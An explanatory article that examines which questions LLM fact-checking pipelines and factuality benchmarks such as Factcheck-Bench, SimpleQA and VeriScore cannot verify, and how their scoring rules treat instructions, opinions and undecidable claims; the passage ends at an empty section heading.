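# Questions that fact-checking pipelines cannot verify: procedures, riddles, judgements, and live or private information

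## What does a fact-checking pipeline do, and which questions fall outside it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce dozens of statements in one answer of ordinary length, some true and some false. Short answers are easy to mark because a grader can compare them with a gold answer, a reference answer fixed in advance, such as "Paris" for "What is the capital of France?" A 150-word biography has no gold answer, since many different biographies of the same person could be correct.

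A fact-checking pipeline splits a model's answer into claims, retrieves evidence for each and labels each claim by whether the evidence supports it. The evidence is text from outside the answer, usually web pages or Wikipedia articles. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that many later systems follow. It found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single label for a whole sentence is too imprecise. It instead checks atomic claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be tested separately. Splitting an answer into atomic claims is called decomposition. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), a study of how to train models to keep to what they know, still uses decomposition, retrieval and verification,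 in that order, both to build its training data and to score the results.

A fact-checking pipeline needs verifiable claims, which are statements about the world that available evidence could show to be true or false. But people also ask chatbots for instructions, advice, and answers to riddles, or ask about this morning's prices and matters that no public page records. *Factcheck-Bench*, a collection of model answers for testing automatic fact-checkers, helps show the method's limits because it describes both what its pipeline does to an answer and which questions were excluded.

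### One answer, eight steps

*Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2024) divides fact-checking into eight steps to test each one separately. Its example question is "Who is the king of Canada?" The model's answer opens with a disclaimer about recent events, then states that Canada has no king because it is a constitutional monarchy. It names Queen Elizabeth II, also queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms, as head of the "Republic of Canada" in 2021. It adds that she has been head of state for 20 years, is arguably the most popular monarch in Canadian history, and features in Canada's Walk of Fame.

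In the first step, decomposition, the pipeline splits the answer into five sentences, sets the disclaimer aside, and cuts the other four into nine atomic claims. The next step, decontextualisation, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. Replacing "She" with "Elizabeth II" is easy, but the "15 other" realms are harder because a checker who reads that phrase without its context cannot tell whether Canada is among the 15. The claim therefore has to say "other than Canada".

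The check-worthiness step then decides which claims deserve a search. It sorts statements into factual claims, opinions, things that are not claims (questions, exclamations, imperatives) and everything else. It drops the statement that Elizabeth II was arguably the most popular monarch because that is an opinion. It also drops the statement that many prominent people appear in the Walk of Fame, which is factual but which Wang and colleagues judged not worth checking. Seven claims go on to the search step.

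For each of the seven claims, the evidence-retrieval step writes search questions, sends them to Google and keeps the five most relevant passages. The stance-detection step labels each passage as completely supporting the claim, partially supporting it, refuting it or irrelevant to it. The sixth step uses the five labels to decide whether the claim is true, false or lacking enough evidence, and therefore whether it needs correcting. The seventh step edits the claims that need correcting.

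| Claim | The five passages | Verdict | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada is a constitutional monarchy | 4 support, 1 irrelevant | True | None |
| Constitutional monarchies have no king | 3 refute, 2 irrelevant | False | Canada has King Charles III |
| Canada is a republic | 5 refute | False | Delete |
| Canada's head in 2021 was Elizabeth II | 1 supports, 2 support in part, 2 irrelevant | True | Name the current monarch, Charles III |
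| Elizabeth II was queen of 15 realms besides Canada | 1 supports, 2 support in part, 2 irrelevant | True | None |
| Elizabeth II has been head of state for 20 years | 1 supports in part, 2 refute, 2 irrelevant | False, after a further search | 70 years, until her death |
| Elizabeth II is in Canada's Walk of Fame | 5 irrelevant | Not enough evidence, then false | Delete |

The eighth step reassembles the answer from the true claims, the corrected claims and the unchecked statements, keeping their original order and removing repetition. The opinion about the most popular monarch therefore stays unchanged, by design. The revised answer printed in the paper also still contains the "Republic of Canada" and the Walk of Fame, which seems unintended, because the previous step had marked both for deletion.

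None of the five passages is relevant to the Walk of Fame claim, so at that point the claim is undecidable, meaning that the retrieved evidence neither supports nor refutes it. The worked example ends by calling it a hallucination, the usual word for a plausible statement that a model has made up, but a failed search is weak evidence that a claim is false. Across the finished dataset, Wang and colleagues found that 2,057 of 3,305 retrieved passages were irrelevant to the claim they were meant to test, and the human annotators had to search for evidence themselves for a third of the claims worth checking.

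### Factual precision

The usual summary of all this labelling is factual precision, the share of the claims extracted from an answer that the evidence supports:

factual precision = (claims the evidence supports) / (all claims extracted)

The Canadian answer scores 3/7, or 43%, counting the seven claims that went forward. Min and colleagues average this score over the prompts a model responds to, leaving out those it declines. They had people check ChatGPT's biographies of 183 individuals against Wikipedia, and the early 2023 version scored 58%.

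The same answer can get a different score depending on how a pipeline treats undecidable claims. Min and colleagues label each relevant claim as either supported or not supported, so a claim without evidence counts against the model. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a model write encyclopedia articles and then checks them, leaves unverifiable claims out of its precision. Under that rule, the Canadian answer scores 3/6, or 50%, when its Walk of Fame claim is left undecided.

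Min and colleagues list three assumptions behind their score: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim carries equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. The second assumption fits the Canadian example poorly, because the user asked about a king, yet the false statement that there is none lowers the score no more than a mistake about the Walk of Fame would. Precision also doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England. Nearly all its statements are correct, but it explains how she lost her place in the succession and not how she regained it and became queen.

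They chose biographies because these mostly consist of specific, objective statements and Wikipedia covers their subjects. They also limited the score's scope from the start, writing that it does not apply when facts are "more nuanced, open-ended, and debatable".

### From 115 examples to 94

*Factcheck-Bench* was meant to cover more than biographies. Wang and colleagues gathered 45 questions in-house, 23 from published failures of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and 22 from their own brainstorming. They took the rest from Dolly-15k, a set of about 15,000 prompts and answers written by employees of the software company Databricks. After some filtering, 1,136 questions with model answers remained. From these, they kept all 45 in-house examples and the Dolly examples whose automatically computed factual precision was below 0.2. The Dolly examples they kept included 33 closed questions, which have one correct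 answer, and 37 open ones, bringing the total to 115.

Five went before annotation began. One was nearly the same as another question. For the other four, the model had given no helpful answer because it had no access to current or individual information:

- which paper had the most citations in the field of question generation;
- which large language model had the most parameters;
- who was general chair of COLING 2023, COLING being a conference on computational linguistics;
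- what awards Professor William Yang Wang had.

These four questions were removed together because the model could not browse the web and so produced nothing to check, but they differ in other ways. The first two are live questions, meaning that the correct answer depends on when someone asks. The name of a conference chair, however, does not change once the event is over, and a professor's awards may well be listed on a public web page. Chatbots with web search would now attempt all four, and a checker would then face the harder problem of deciding which day's answer to count as correct.

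Another 16 examples were dropped during annotation, reducing the total from 110 to 94. Wang and colleagues say that all 16 lacked a standard gold answer. They list seven questions "involving a flow of procedures", six non-factual questions, one riddle, one broken answer and one case on which the annotators could not agree. Most of the losses were open questions. Of the 37 open questions, 25 remained, compared with 30 of the 33 closed questions and 39 of the 45 in-house questions.

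The stated reason, that these questions have no gold answer, does not quite explain why they were removed, because it would also disqualify most of the dataset. Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that the factuality of long free-form output is hard to evaluate because there is no single gold answer, and they check individual claims to get around this problem. A more plausible reason for removing the seven procedures and the riddle is that looking up individual claims would not settle whether the answer was right.

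Not counting the duplicate, the broken answer and the disagreement, 18 of the 115 examples (16%) were excluded because of what they asked. This is not an estimate of how often real users ask such questions, because Wang and colleagues wanted examples that were "fact-intensive and factually-false", and every filter they used to find them shifted the proportions. They used only two of Dolly's eight categories, leaving out brainstorming and creative writing, among others. They also discarded the Dolly questions that ChatGPT did not answer, which probably removed some live questions. From the published failures, they took only factual errors, not failures of reasoning, mathematics or coding. The filter that kept answers scoring below 0.2 may have had the opposite effect, because an answer made up of instructions gives an automatic verifier little to support and can score that low without containing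 an error. In a sample of actual use, *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) classed 60% of information-seeking queries as needing more than factual retrieval.

### What the pipeline misses in a procedure

Wang and colleagues wrote that users may expect an assessment of any answer, including answers to the questions dropped from the dataset. In their view, procedures, riddles and non-factual questions also "need to be verified", but current pipelines cannot do this because they check only facts. Wang and colleagues considered the causality and overall logic of answers under-explored.

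Their section on limitations is more specific. Current approaches, including their own, cannot check whether a procedure such as a recipe is logically correct overall, or detect that its steps are out of order. This is because they decompose the text into atomic claims. If a recipe has the cook heat eggs and sugar in a double boiler and then add them to mascarpone, one claim covers heating the eggs and sugar and another covers adding them to the mascarpone. If the two steps are reversed, both claims keep the same wording, evidence and factual precision, even though the recipe no longer works.

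Many recipe steps may never reach the search engine, because the check-worthiness step classifies imperatives such as "heat the eggs and sugar" as "not a claim". *LLMpedia* has a rule that excludes instructions, opinions and hypotheticals. An omitted step leaves no sentence to check, but it may be what *How2Everything* (2026), a test of how-to answers, calls a critical failure, meaning one that would stop a person who followed the procedure from reaching the goal.

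Wang and colleagues describe a related problem that also affects ordinary factual answers. Claims depend on one another, so if the first is false, the entire text may have to be discarded. A pipeline that edits claims one at a time has no step to check for this.

### Wording does not settle the matter

The excluded questions can't be recognised by their form alone, because some questions that begin with "how do you" are not excluded. In discussing the dataset, Wang and colleagues give "How do you play an E major chord on a guitar?" as a typical open question, one with several correct answers, and not as a procedure. That seems right. There are several ways to play the chord, but each has a chart showing which fingers go on which strings, and each placement is a checkable claim.

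In *WildSEEK*, too, a question's wording does not determine its category. Ceron and colleagues divide queries into factoid ones, which a single verifiable source can satisfy, and analytical ones, which cover procedural instructions, comparisons, predictions and advice. They label "How do I calculate the VAT of a shopping list in the Philippines?" factoid and "How do I learn effectively if I'm mentally drained after work?" analytical. They measure factuality only for the factoid queries, using a pipeline called *Loki* (2024). They score answers to the analytical queries for other qualities, such as flattery and bias, but not for correctness.

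Questions that begin with "what" are also hard to sort. *Typed-RAG* (2025), a system that handles non-factual questions according to their type, gives "What are some of the best Portuguese wines?" as an example of a request for opinion based on experience. It classes a question about the difference between the medical terms dysphagia and odynophagia as a comparison, though a medical dictionary would answer it. "Who is the king of Canada?", the example question for the eight-step pipeline, is a live question, because its correct answer was different before September 2022. The pipeline can still handle it because the change is rare and widely reported, so a fresh search finds it.

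Even with the awkward questions removed, 30 of the 661 claims worth checking in the 94 retained answers stayed undetermined after the annotators searched by hand. Some required expert knowledge, for instance of genes or black holes, and others concerned private details such as a person's preferences or a company's revenue. Under Wang and colleagues' annotation guidelines, a fact is "uncheckable" when no public page records it, as with personal experience, and annotators may return an empty list of evidence. Later audits found similar problems. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) re-examined 100 items from this dataset, after filtering out unverifiable statements, and still set 8 aside. The analysis of failed checks in *FIRE* (2024), another fact-checking system, mentions claims about the origin of fortune cookies, whose truth depends on whose account one accepts.

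Looking at what a checker would need but cannot get is a more reliable way to identify these questions than looking at their wording. Some questions lack several things at once. For example, the question of which phone to buy today has no single answer, and the best choices change over time. The table therefore lists only the main thing missing for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | What it lacks |
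|---|---|---|
| Procedure | How do I make this dessert? | A source that states that these steps, in this order, reach the goal |
| Riddle or reasoning question | Did Aristotle use a laptop? | A source that states the answer, which someone has to infer |
| Judgement | What are some of the best Portuguese wines? | A single answer |
| Live question | Which large language model has the most parameters? | A stable answer |
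| Private or unknown matter | What was the unpublished revenue of this company? | Public evidence |

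## Why do benchmark builders leave these questions out?

Wang and colleagues removed the procedures and the riddle from *Factcheck-Bench* during annotation, after collecting them. Other builders of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers, set rules beforehand for which questions to include. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI released in October 2024, has unusually explicit rules, and later benchmarks have kept most of them.

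### SimpleQA's rules

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets five conditions for its questions. Each question must have a single, indisputable answer. The answer must not change over time, and a web page must support it. At least one of four answers from OpenAI models must be wrong, so that the test is hard. The question must also have been answerable by the end of 2023.

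Whether a question met the first two conditions often depended on its wording. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has at least two correct answers, Chicago and a law firm, so the writer had to ask for the city or the company. Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* may change with each new season, so the writer had to name the season. A writer could make some live questions usable in this way, but a question about a fixed point in the past no longer tests whether a model's information is current.

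OpenAI hired people it calls AI trainers to write the questions, and used ChatGPT to flag those that broke the rules. A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the original answer, and judged whether it had one indisputable answer that would stay the same. Wei and colleagues dropped a question if the two answers differed, if the second trainer judged that it failed this test, or if all the supporting pages came from one website.

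As a last check, a third trainer answered 1,000 randomly chosen questions and matched the agreed answer 94.4% of the time. Of the 56 mismatches, 15 were the automatic grader's mistakes and 13 were the trainer's, such as giving only the year when the question asked for the month too. The other 28 came from real faults in the data that earlier screening had missed, so Wei and colleagues put the error rate at about 3%. Typical faults were a question about the distance between two cities that did not specify road or air, and a question for which two reputable websites gave different dates for when Richard Nixon left the Naval Reserve.

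### What SimpleQA Verified changed

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed most of the others for reasons unrelated to doubtful answers.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed |
|---|---|
| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 |
| Source's publisher restricts use by AI companies | 809 |
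| Too many of the same topic or answer type | 637 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources | 145 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 |

The 145 ambiguous or conflicting questions make up 12% of the pool of 1,218, still more than the original error estimate of 3%. Part of the gap probably arose because Haas and colleagues had already thinned out similar questions, preferring to keep those that leading models got wrong. Good models tend to be marked wrong on questions with faulty gold answers, so this step favoured keeping such questions.

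They also loosened the marking of numbers. Under the old rules, a model that answered 2,111,532 for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 was marked wrong, because the gold answer was 2,111,578. The new gold answer has an acceptable range of roughly 5% either way. Small counts still need an exact match. Changing the gold answers in this way, without changing the questions, raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

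In the original set, 33% of the answers were dates, 24% people, 15% numbers and 10% places. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test, gives the new shares on its *SimpleQA Verified* page as 22% dates, 20% people, 19% numbers and 15% places, with a quarter in other categories. The mix is more even, but the answers are still names, figures or something equally short. Haas and colleagues classed only 3.7% of the questions as needing any reasoning.

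Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the 2025 paper with an F1 score of 55.6, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions it answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answered correctly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported plain accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for its predecessor, and newer models have since replaced both. All these scores are for models working from memory. Performance was nearly perfect with web search, so Haas and colleagues recommend the test only for measuring what a model can recall unaided.

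### What the FACTS suite filters out

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader benchmark, Google's FACTS suite. It has four parts, each with its own rules.

FACTS Parametric has 2,104 questions that a model answers from memory. Each must ask for one fact with one short answer, and the fact must be permanent or tied to a date. FACTS Parametric excludes yes-or-no questions because a model could guess the answer. A Wikipedia page must support each answer, since models have very likely trained on Wikipedia and so had a chance to learn it. Annotators marked an answer as inaccurate when sources disagreed or when they could find no source, and questions that a simple correction couldn't fix were dropped.

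FACTS Search gives the model a search engine but still excludes live questions, because three raters had to agree that each of its 1,884 answers was correct, unique and unlikely to change in the next five years. It does include questions that take several steps of reasoning. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, whom the model must first identify from their opponents and their Olympic records.

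In FACTS Grounding, the model writes a long answer based on a document it receives. Cheng and colleagues told prompt writers to avoid anything that required creativity, expert knowledge, mathematical or logical reasoning, or interpretation of an author's tone or intent. This is probably because the grader compares the answer with the document, and the document alone would not show whether such an answer was good.

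FACTS Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images. Its builders kept objective requests for information, including some that require reasoning about a scene. For each question, annotators listed the essential facts a good answer should contain.

### The case for exclusion

The best argument for these rules is that grading is much less reliable without them. SimpleQA uses an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its grades and disagreed with two. In FACTS Grounding, where answers are long, the two judges that Cheng and colleagues chose agreed with human raters on only 76% and 72% of 320 test responses. A judge that approved everything would have scored about 79%, because that many of the responses were sound, but it would have caught no errors. Cheng and colleagues therefore did not select judges on agreement alone. Wei and colleagues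 checked their own benchmark, and only informally, but the gap is too wide for that to explain much of it.

Questions with a single, short, unchanging answer have other advantages. When two annotators disagree, the question is probably faulty, and the builder can fix it or throw it out. Short answers take little work to produce and grade. If the correct answers never change, a builder can compare this year's model with last year's. When a model answers from memory, a wrong answer can't be due to a bad search result or an outdated web page, so the error is the model's unless the gold answer is wrong.

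A test could include some of the excluded kinds of question without losing all of these advantages. The table shows which advantages it could keep for each kind.

| Kind of question | Automatic grading | Agreement between annotators | Low cost | Comparison over time | Clear blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | No, many versions are correct | Partly, on whether the steps work | No, it takes an expert or a trial | Mostly | Partly, since the person following it can slip |
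| Riddle or reasoning question | Yes, if the answer is short | Mostly, but some riddles have several solutions | Yes | Yes | Partly, since a fact or an inference may be at fault |
| Judgement | No | No | No, it takes many raters | Partly, since tastes and products change | No, there is no agreed error |
| Live question | Yes, with a fresh gold answer | Yes, on a given day | No, the answers need upkeep | No | Partly, since the gold answer may be out of date |
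| Private or unknown matter | Yes, if the right response is to abstain | Partly, since it is hard to show that nothing is public | Mostly | Partly, since facts come out | Yes, a confident answer is a guess |

Judgements fail almost every requirement for a benchmark question, so a builder who wants a clean test has good reason to leave them out. Builders leave out procedures mainly because they are hard to grade and expensive to include. Live questions are easy to mark on any given day, but builders leave them out because the answers have to be kept up to date and scores can't be compared over time.

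The case for leaving out reasoning questions is much weaker. FACTS Search includes them and still uses short gold answers, so the answer format doesn't rule them out. The better reason to keep them out of a memory test is that a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed. If a model gives the wrong total for several boxers, it may have identified the wrong boxer or added incorrectly.

Questions about private or unknown matters are easy to grade too. SimpleQA's judge already grades abstention (declining to answer or saying that the answer cannot be known) as "not attempted". But every question in the set has a public answer, so abstention is never the best response. A builder could add questions with no public answer and count abstention as correct. The hard part would be making sure that the answer was not public.

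Fixed answers also don't guarantee that scores can be compared over time. In August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test was a guessing game with no penalty for errors, and retired its earlier scores. Without that instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%, so the scores partly reflected how readily each model guessed. Fixed questions can also leak into training data, which Epoch AI suspects happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

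### Does ease of grading decide what gets measured?

Critics can object that this kind of selection leads builders to measure whatever is easiest to mark, even if it has all the advantages above. Their objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with a gold answer, and 40.7% used only exact match. Only 17.1% used an LLM judge. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and about half offered evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

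This is consistent with the objection but does not prove it. Exact matching is the sensible way to mark arithmetic, for instance, and the review does not show how many builders would have chosen other tasks if marking took no time or money. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

The evidence about SimpleQA is more direct, because its builders say why they narrowed it. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives "easy grading" as the reason for requiring a single answer, and Wei and colleagues write that they chose to "sidestep the open-endedness of language models". The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Founding dates fit the rules well because they are short, permanent and obscure enough to trip up a model, but few users are likely to want them. Haas and colleagues suspect that the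 question writers' incentives were to blame, and rules that reward such questions would have made the problem worse.

Leaving these questions out would do little harm if scores on the questions that are kept predicted how well models handle the ones left out. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the standard way to check this. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity), and the pattern should also separate that ability from others (discriminant validity). For SimpleQA, this would mean checking whether models that recall more birthdays and award winners also write procedures that work and give sounder advice. Wei and colleagues had not established even the easier link between short factual answers and long ones, which they called an open question. Two years later, *Do Factuality Methods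 Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a comparison of five training methods, still scores short and long answers separately.

### Are the narrow tests labelled as narrow?

Builders can reply that using a narrow, clean measure is honest as long as they call it narrow. Bean and colleagues similarly ask builders, in their checklist, to state a test's scope and acknowledge what it leaves out.

SimpleQA does well by that standard. Wei and colleagues put "short-form" in their title, say that they measure "one dimension of factuality" and name the restriction to short questions as a main limitation. Haas and colleagues say in their title that they measure "parametric knowledge", meaning what a model has stored from training. Google DeepMind repeats both qualifications on its *Evals* page, and the UK AI Security Institute lists the two tests under "Knowledge" on its *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* page.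 Anthropic is equally careful in reporting on its model Mythos 5.1, where it refers to "closed-book factual questions".

People tend to leave out the qualifications when they report scores elsewhere. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, puts SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Grounding under the heading "Factuality", although the descriptions beneath are precise. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists SimpleQA Verified among 59 tests used to calculate a single index of general capability. The rule that questions must be hard has also misled people. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, at first took low SimpleQA scores as a sign of the models' overall ability. It later published a correction explaining that every question had been chosen because at least one model had got it wrong.

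The FACTS suite has the weakest labelling. Cheng and colleagues call it "comprehensive" and "holistic", and present the average of its four parts as a measure of overall factuality. They name video, fast-changing information and some uses of tools as gaps, but do not mention procedures, advice or questions with no public answer. Press coverage went further, with VentureBeat writing of an industry-wide "factuality wall" and The Decoder introducing the suite as a measure of "AI model reliability", which most readers would take to include whether a model's instructions work.

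## What happens to advice and other uncheckable sentences in an answer that is scored?

Answers can contain procedures and judgements even when a benchmark excludes questions that ask for them. A model asked why bread rises may explain what yeast does, then advise the reader to use strong flour, call the smell wonderful and compare gluten to a net of elastic bands. A fact-checking pipeline has to handle the advice, the opinion and the comparison in some way before it can compute a score, and the pipelines in common use handle them differently.

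### Pipelines that extract everything

FActScore and SAFE (the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, 2024) both turn every sentence into atomic claims and treat every claim as checkable. SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged but searches Google instead of Wikipedia for evidence. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tested SAFE's extraction and found that it produced "I am 1000% better" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" as claims to verify. No web page is likely to support either, so both would count against the answer just as a factual error would.

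SAFE has a later step that drops claims irrelevant to the question. Advice about kneading is relevant to a question about bread, though, so the step would probably keep it. Song and colleagues also found that the relevance check removed some verifiable claims.

Splitting sentences into small claims makes the problem worse. From a sentence praising Longwood House, SAFE extracted four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first two are factual and the last two are opinions, and all four count toward the score.

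### VeriScore: only events and states

Song and colleagues designed their pipeline, VeriScore, to extract only verifiable claims, so its extraction model ignores advice, fiction and subjective opinion. They define a verifiable claim as a description of a single event or state, with whatever details of time, place and identity a checker needs. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" describes a state. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that it can replace pronouns with names.

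VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, collects up to ten results, and has a model decide whether they support the claim. If C is the set of claims extracted from an answer r, and S(r) is the number of them that the evidence supports, the score is:

precision: P(r) = S(r) / |C|

recall: R_K(r) = min(S(r) / K, 1)

F1@K(r) = 2 × P(r) × R_K(r) / (P(r) + R_K(r)), or 0 if S(r) = 0

A model's VeriScore is its average F1@K over all the prompts in a domain. (The formula printed for S in the paper also divides by |C|. This must be a slip, because precision would then divide by |C| twice.)

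K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers for that domain. Recall therefore depends on how many supported claims an answer contains, not on which claims they are. Instructions never count towards K, so a how-to answer loses recall for every sentence that gives instructions instead of claims. An answer that contains only instructions scores zero, even if the instructions are good.

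To see whether the extractor really skipped uncheckable text, Song and colleagues ran it on GPT-4's answers in several domains.

| Kind of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Stories written from creative prompts | 0.03 |
| ShareGPT (requests from conversations that ChatGPT users shared) | 0.92 |
| Plain-language explanations | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
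| Continuations of non-fiction books | 2.31 |

These figures are ratios rather than percentages because one sentence can contain several claims. The stories averaged 34 sentences, so the extractor found about one claim per story. ShareGPT is the closest of these to everyday use, and its answers contain less than half as many verifiable claims per sentence as the biographies used to develop FActScore. A factuality score for everyday answers therefore covers less of what the model wrote than a score for biographies does. Song and colleagues also found that a model's score on one task does not necessarily predict its score on another.

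### Claims that the evidence does not settle

Filtering out advice and opinion still leaves many claims that nobody can settle. Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims that VeriScore extracted, using the search results it retrieved for those claims.

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: the results did not settle some part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
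| Inconclusive: the results disagreed | 7 | 2.2% |

Some of the inconclusive claims were too vague to check, such as one about an unnamed "systematic review" of nicotine research. For others, the search results confirmed the parts of the claim but not the connection between them, which is a particular risk with longer claims. One answer, for example, said that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. A search can easily confirm that Johnson was impeached, but whether his impeachment set that precedent is a matter of historical interpretation.

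Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive ones into a single "unsupported" category for all later experiments. This simplifies the verifier's task but changes what the score means. Of the 144 claims in the merged category, 135 were inconclusive rather than contradicted. If inconclusive claims count as failures, precision over the whole sample is 55%, but this does not imply an error rate of 45%. If the calculation leaves them out, precision is 95% (176 of 185).

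Leaving out the inconclusive claims would excuse many fabrications, because a checker often finds nothing about an obscure detail that a model has invented. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Its annotators investigated 570 claims that an automatic pipeline had found undecidable, and judged 57% of them factual and 43% not. Counting all such claims as errors would therefore usually be wrong, but ignoring them would hide many errors.

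### VERIFY: labels by type and a third verdict

FactBench consists of 1,000 prompts from real conversations, chosen because models' answers to them often contained errors or claims that could not be confirmed. Recipe requests make up 4.9% of the prompts and travel itineraries 8.9%, so many of the answers are bound to contain instructions and recommendations. FactBench's pipeline, VERIFY, first has a model split each answer into units and label each one as a fact, viewpoint, instruction, question, disclaimer, code or another type. Only facts and viewpoints go on to the search step.

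The prompt for this step includes an answer comparing two graphics cards. A card's number of processing cores is a fact, "The RTX 3060 is a powerful GPU" is a viewpoint, and the suggestion to consider power consumption is an instruction. VERIFY would check the viewpoint, whereas VeriScore is meant to ignore it as an opinion. Both pipelines discard the suggestion.

VERIFY searches Google in five rounds, refining the query each time, and then labels each unit as supported, unsupported (meaning that the evidence contradicts it) or undecidable. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues combine the labels into a hallucination score, for which lower is better:

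H(R) = (|US| + α|UD|) / √|V|

Here US is the set of unsupported units in an answer R, UD is the set of undecidable ones, and V is the set of all facts and viewpoints checked. They set α to 0.5, so an undecidable unit lowers the score half as much as a contradicted one. This weight is close to the share of undecidable claims that their annotators judged not factual, which was 43%.

Because of the square root, the score depends on an answer's length as well as its error rate. An answer with one contradicted unit out of four scores 1/√4, or 0.5, while one with four out of sixteen scores 4/√16, or 1. The longer answer gets twice the penalty for the same share of errors. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues chose the square root so that errors in long answers would still register.

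They also report ordinary factual precision, in which an undecidable unit counts fully against the model. This may explain why Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters scored slightly lower on precision than the 70-billion version (68.6% against 70.1% on the hardest prompts), even though fewer of its statements were contradicted. The larger model used more words such as "solid" and "well-known". When it called a book about the Debian operating system a "solid foundation", VERIFY labelled the statement undecidable. The smaller model called the same book a guide to Debian basics, which VERIFY labelled supported. So at least part of the larger model's lower score came from its choice of adjectives.

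### What the correlations with human judgement cover

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues report that VERIFY's verdicts correlate with human judgement at 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match) for claims that annotators found evidence to support, and at 0.73 for all other claims. The 0.73 covers both claims that the evidence refuted and claims that the annotators could not settle.

Both figures come from 160 answers that four models gave to the same 40 prompts, and cover only claims that two annotators accepted as verifiable and self-contained. They therefore do not show how well VERIFY separates advice from fact.

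VERIFY's 0.97 correlation for supported claims is also less impressive than it looks. Factcheck-GPT, the pipeline behind *Factcheck-Bench*, matches it, and SAFE reaches 0.95. The figures probably compare the number of claims with each label in each answer, not the share, because with only two labels the shares would give identical correlations. Longer answers contain more supported claims whoever counts them, which would raise the correlation for every pipeline. The pipelines differ more on the remaining claims, where VERIFY reaches 0.73, Factcheck-GPT 0.66, SAFE 0.60 and FActScore 0.29.

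The choice of pipeline has a large effect on the final score. For the same GPT-4o answers to the hardest prompts, factual precision was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. The scores differ only partly because the pipelines treat uncheckable sentences differently. The pipelines also split text differently, FActScore searches only Wikipedia, and Factcheck-GPT relies on a model's memory when it finds no evidence.

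### One loaf, several scores

An invented example can isolate the effect of the treatment. Suppose someone asks how to bake a wholemeal loaf, and the answer contains ten statements:

- Four facts that a search supports: yeast is a fungus, fermenting yeast gives off carbon dioxide, wholemeal flour contains bran, and gluten forms when wheat flour meets water.
- One statement for which a search finds no evidence either way: the first loaf tins came from Bristol.
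- Five instructions: mix 500 g of flour with water, yeast and 10 g of salt; knead for ten minutes; leave the dough to rise for an hour; shape it and put it in a tin; bake it for 35 minutes.

If the verifier finds no support for the instructions, the answer can get any of these scores:

| Treatment | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Every statement counts | 4/10 | 40% |
| Only verifiable claims count | 4/5 | 80% |
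| Only verifiable claims that the evidence settles count | 4/4 | 100% |
| VeriScore's F1@K, with K = 8 | precision 80%, recall 50% | 62% |
| VERIFY's hallucination score | 0.5/√5 | 0.22 (lower is better) |

If the first instruction called for 100 g of salt instead of 10 g, the loaf would be inedible, but none of the scores would change. The instruction was already counted as unsupported in the first row and wasn't counted in the others. Adding four more true facts about yeast would raise the F1@K from 62% to 94% without improving the recipe.

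A pipeline that extracts everything might do a little better if its search found similar recipes. It could then support all five of the original instructions, giving that answer a score of 90%, and reject the instruction with too much salt, giving the altered answer 80%. Even then, the mistake that ruins the loaf would lower the score no more than a mistake about how yeast is classified.

### Newer pipelines still discard instructions

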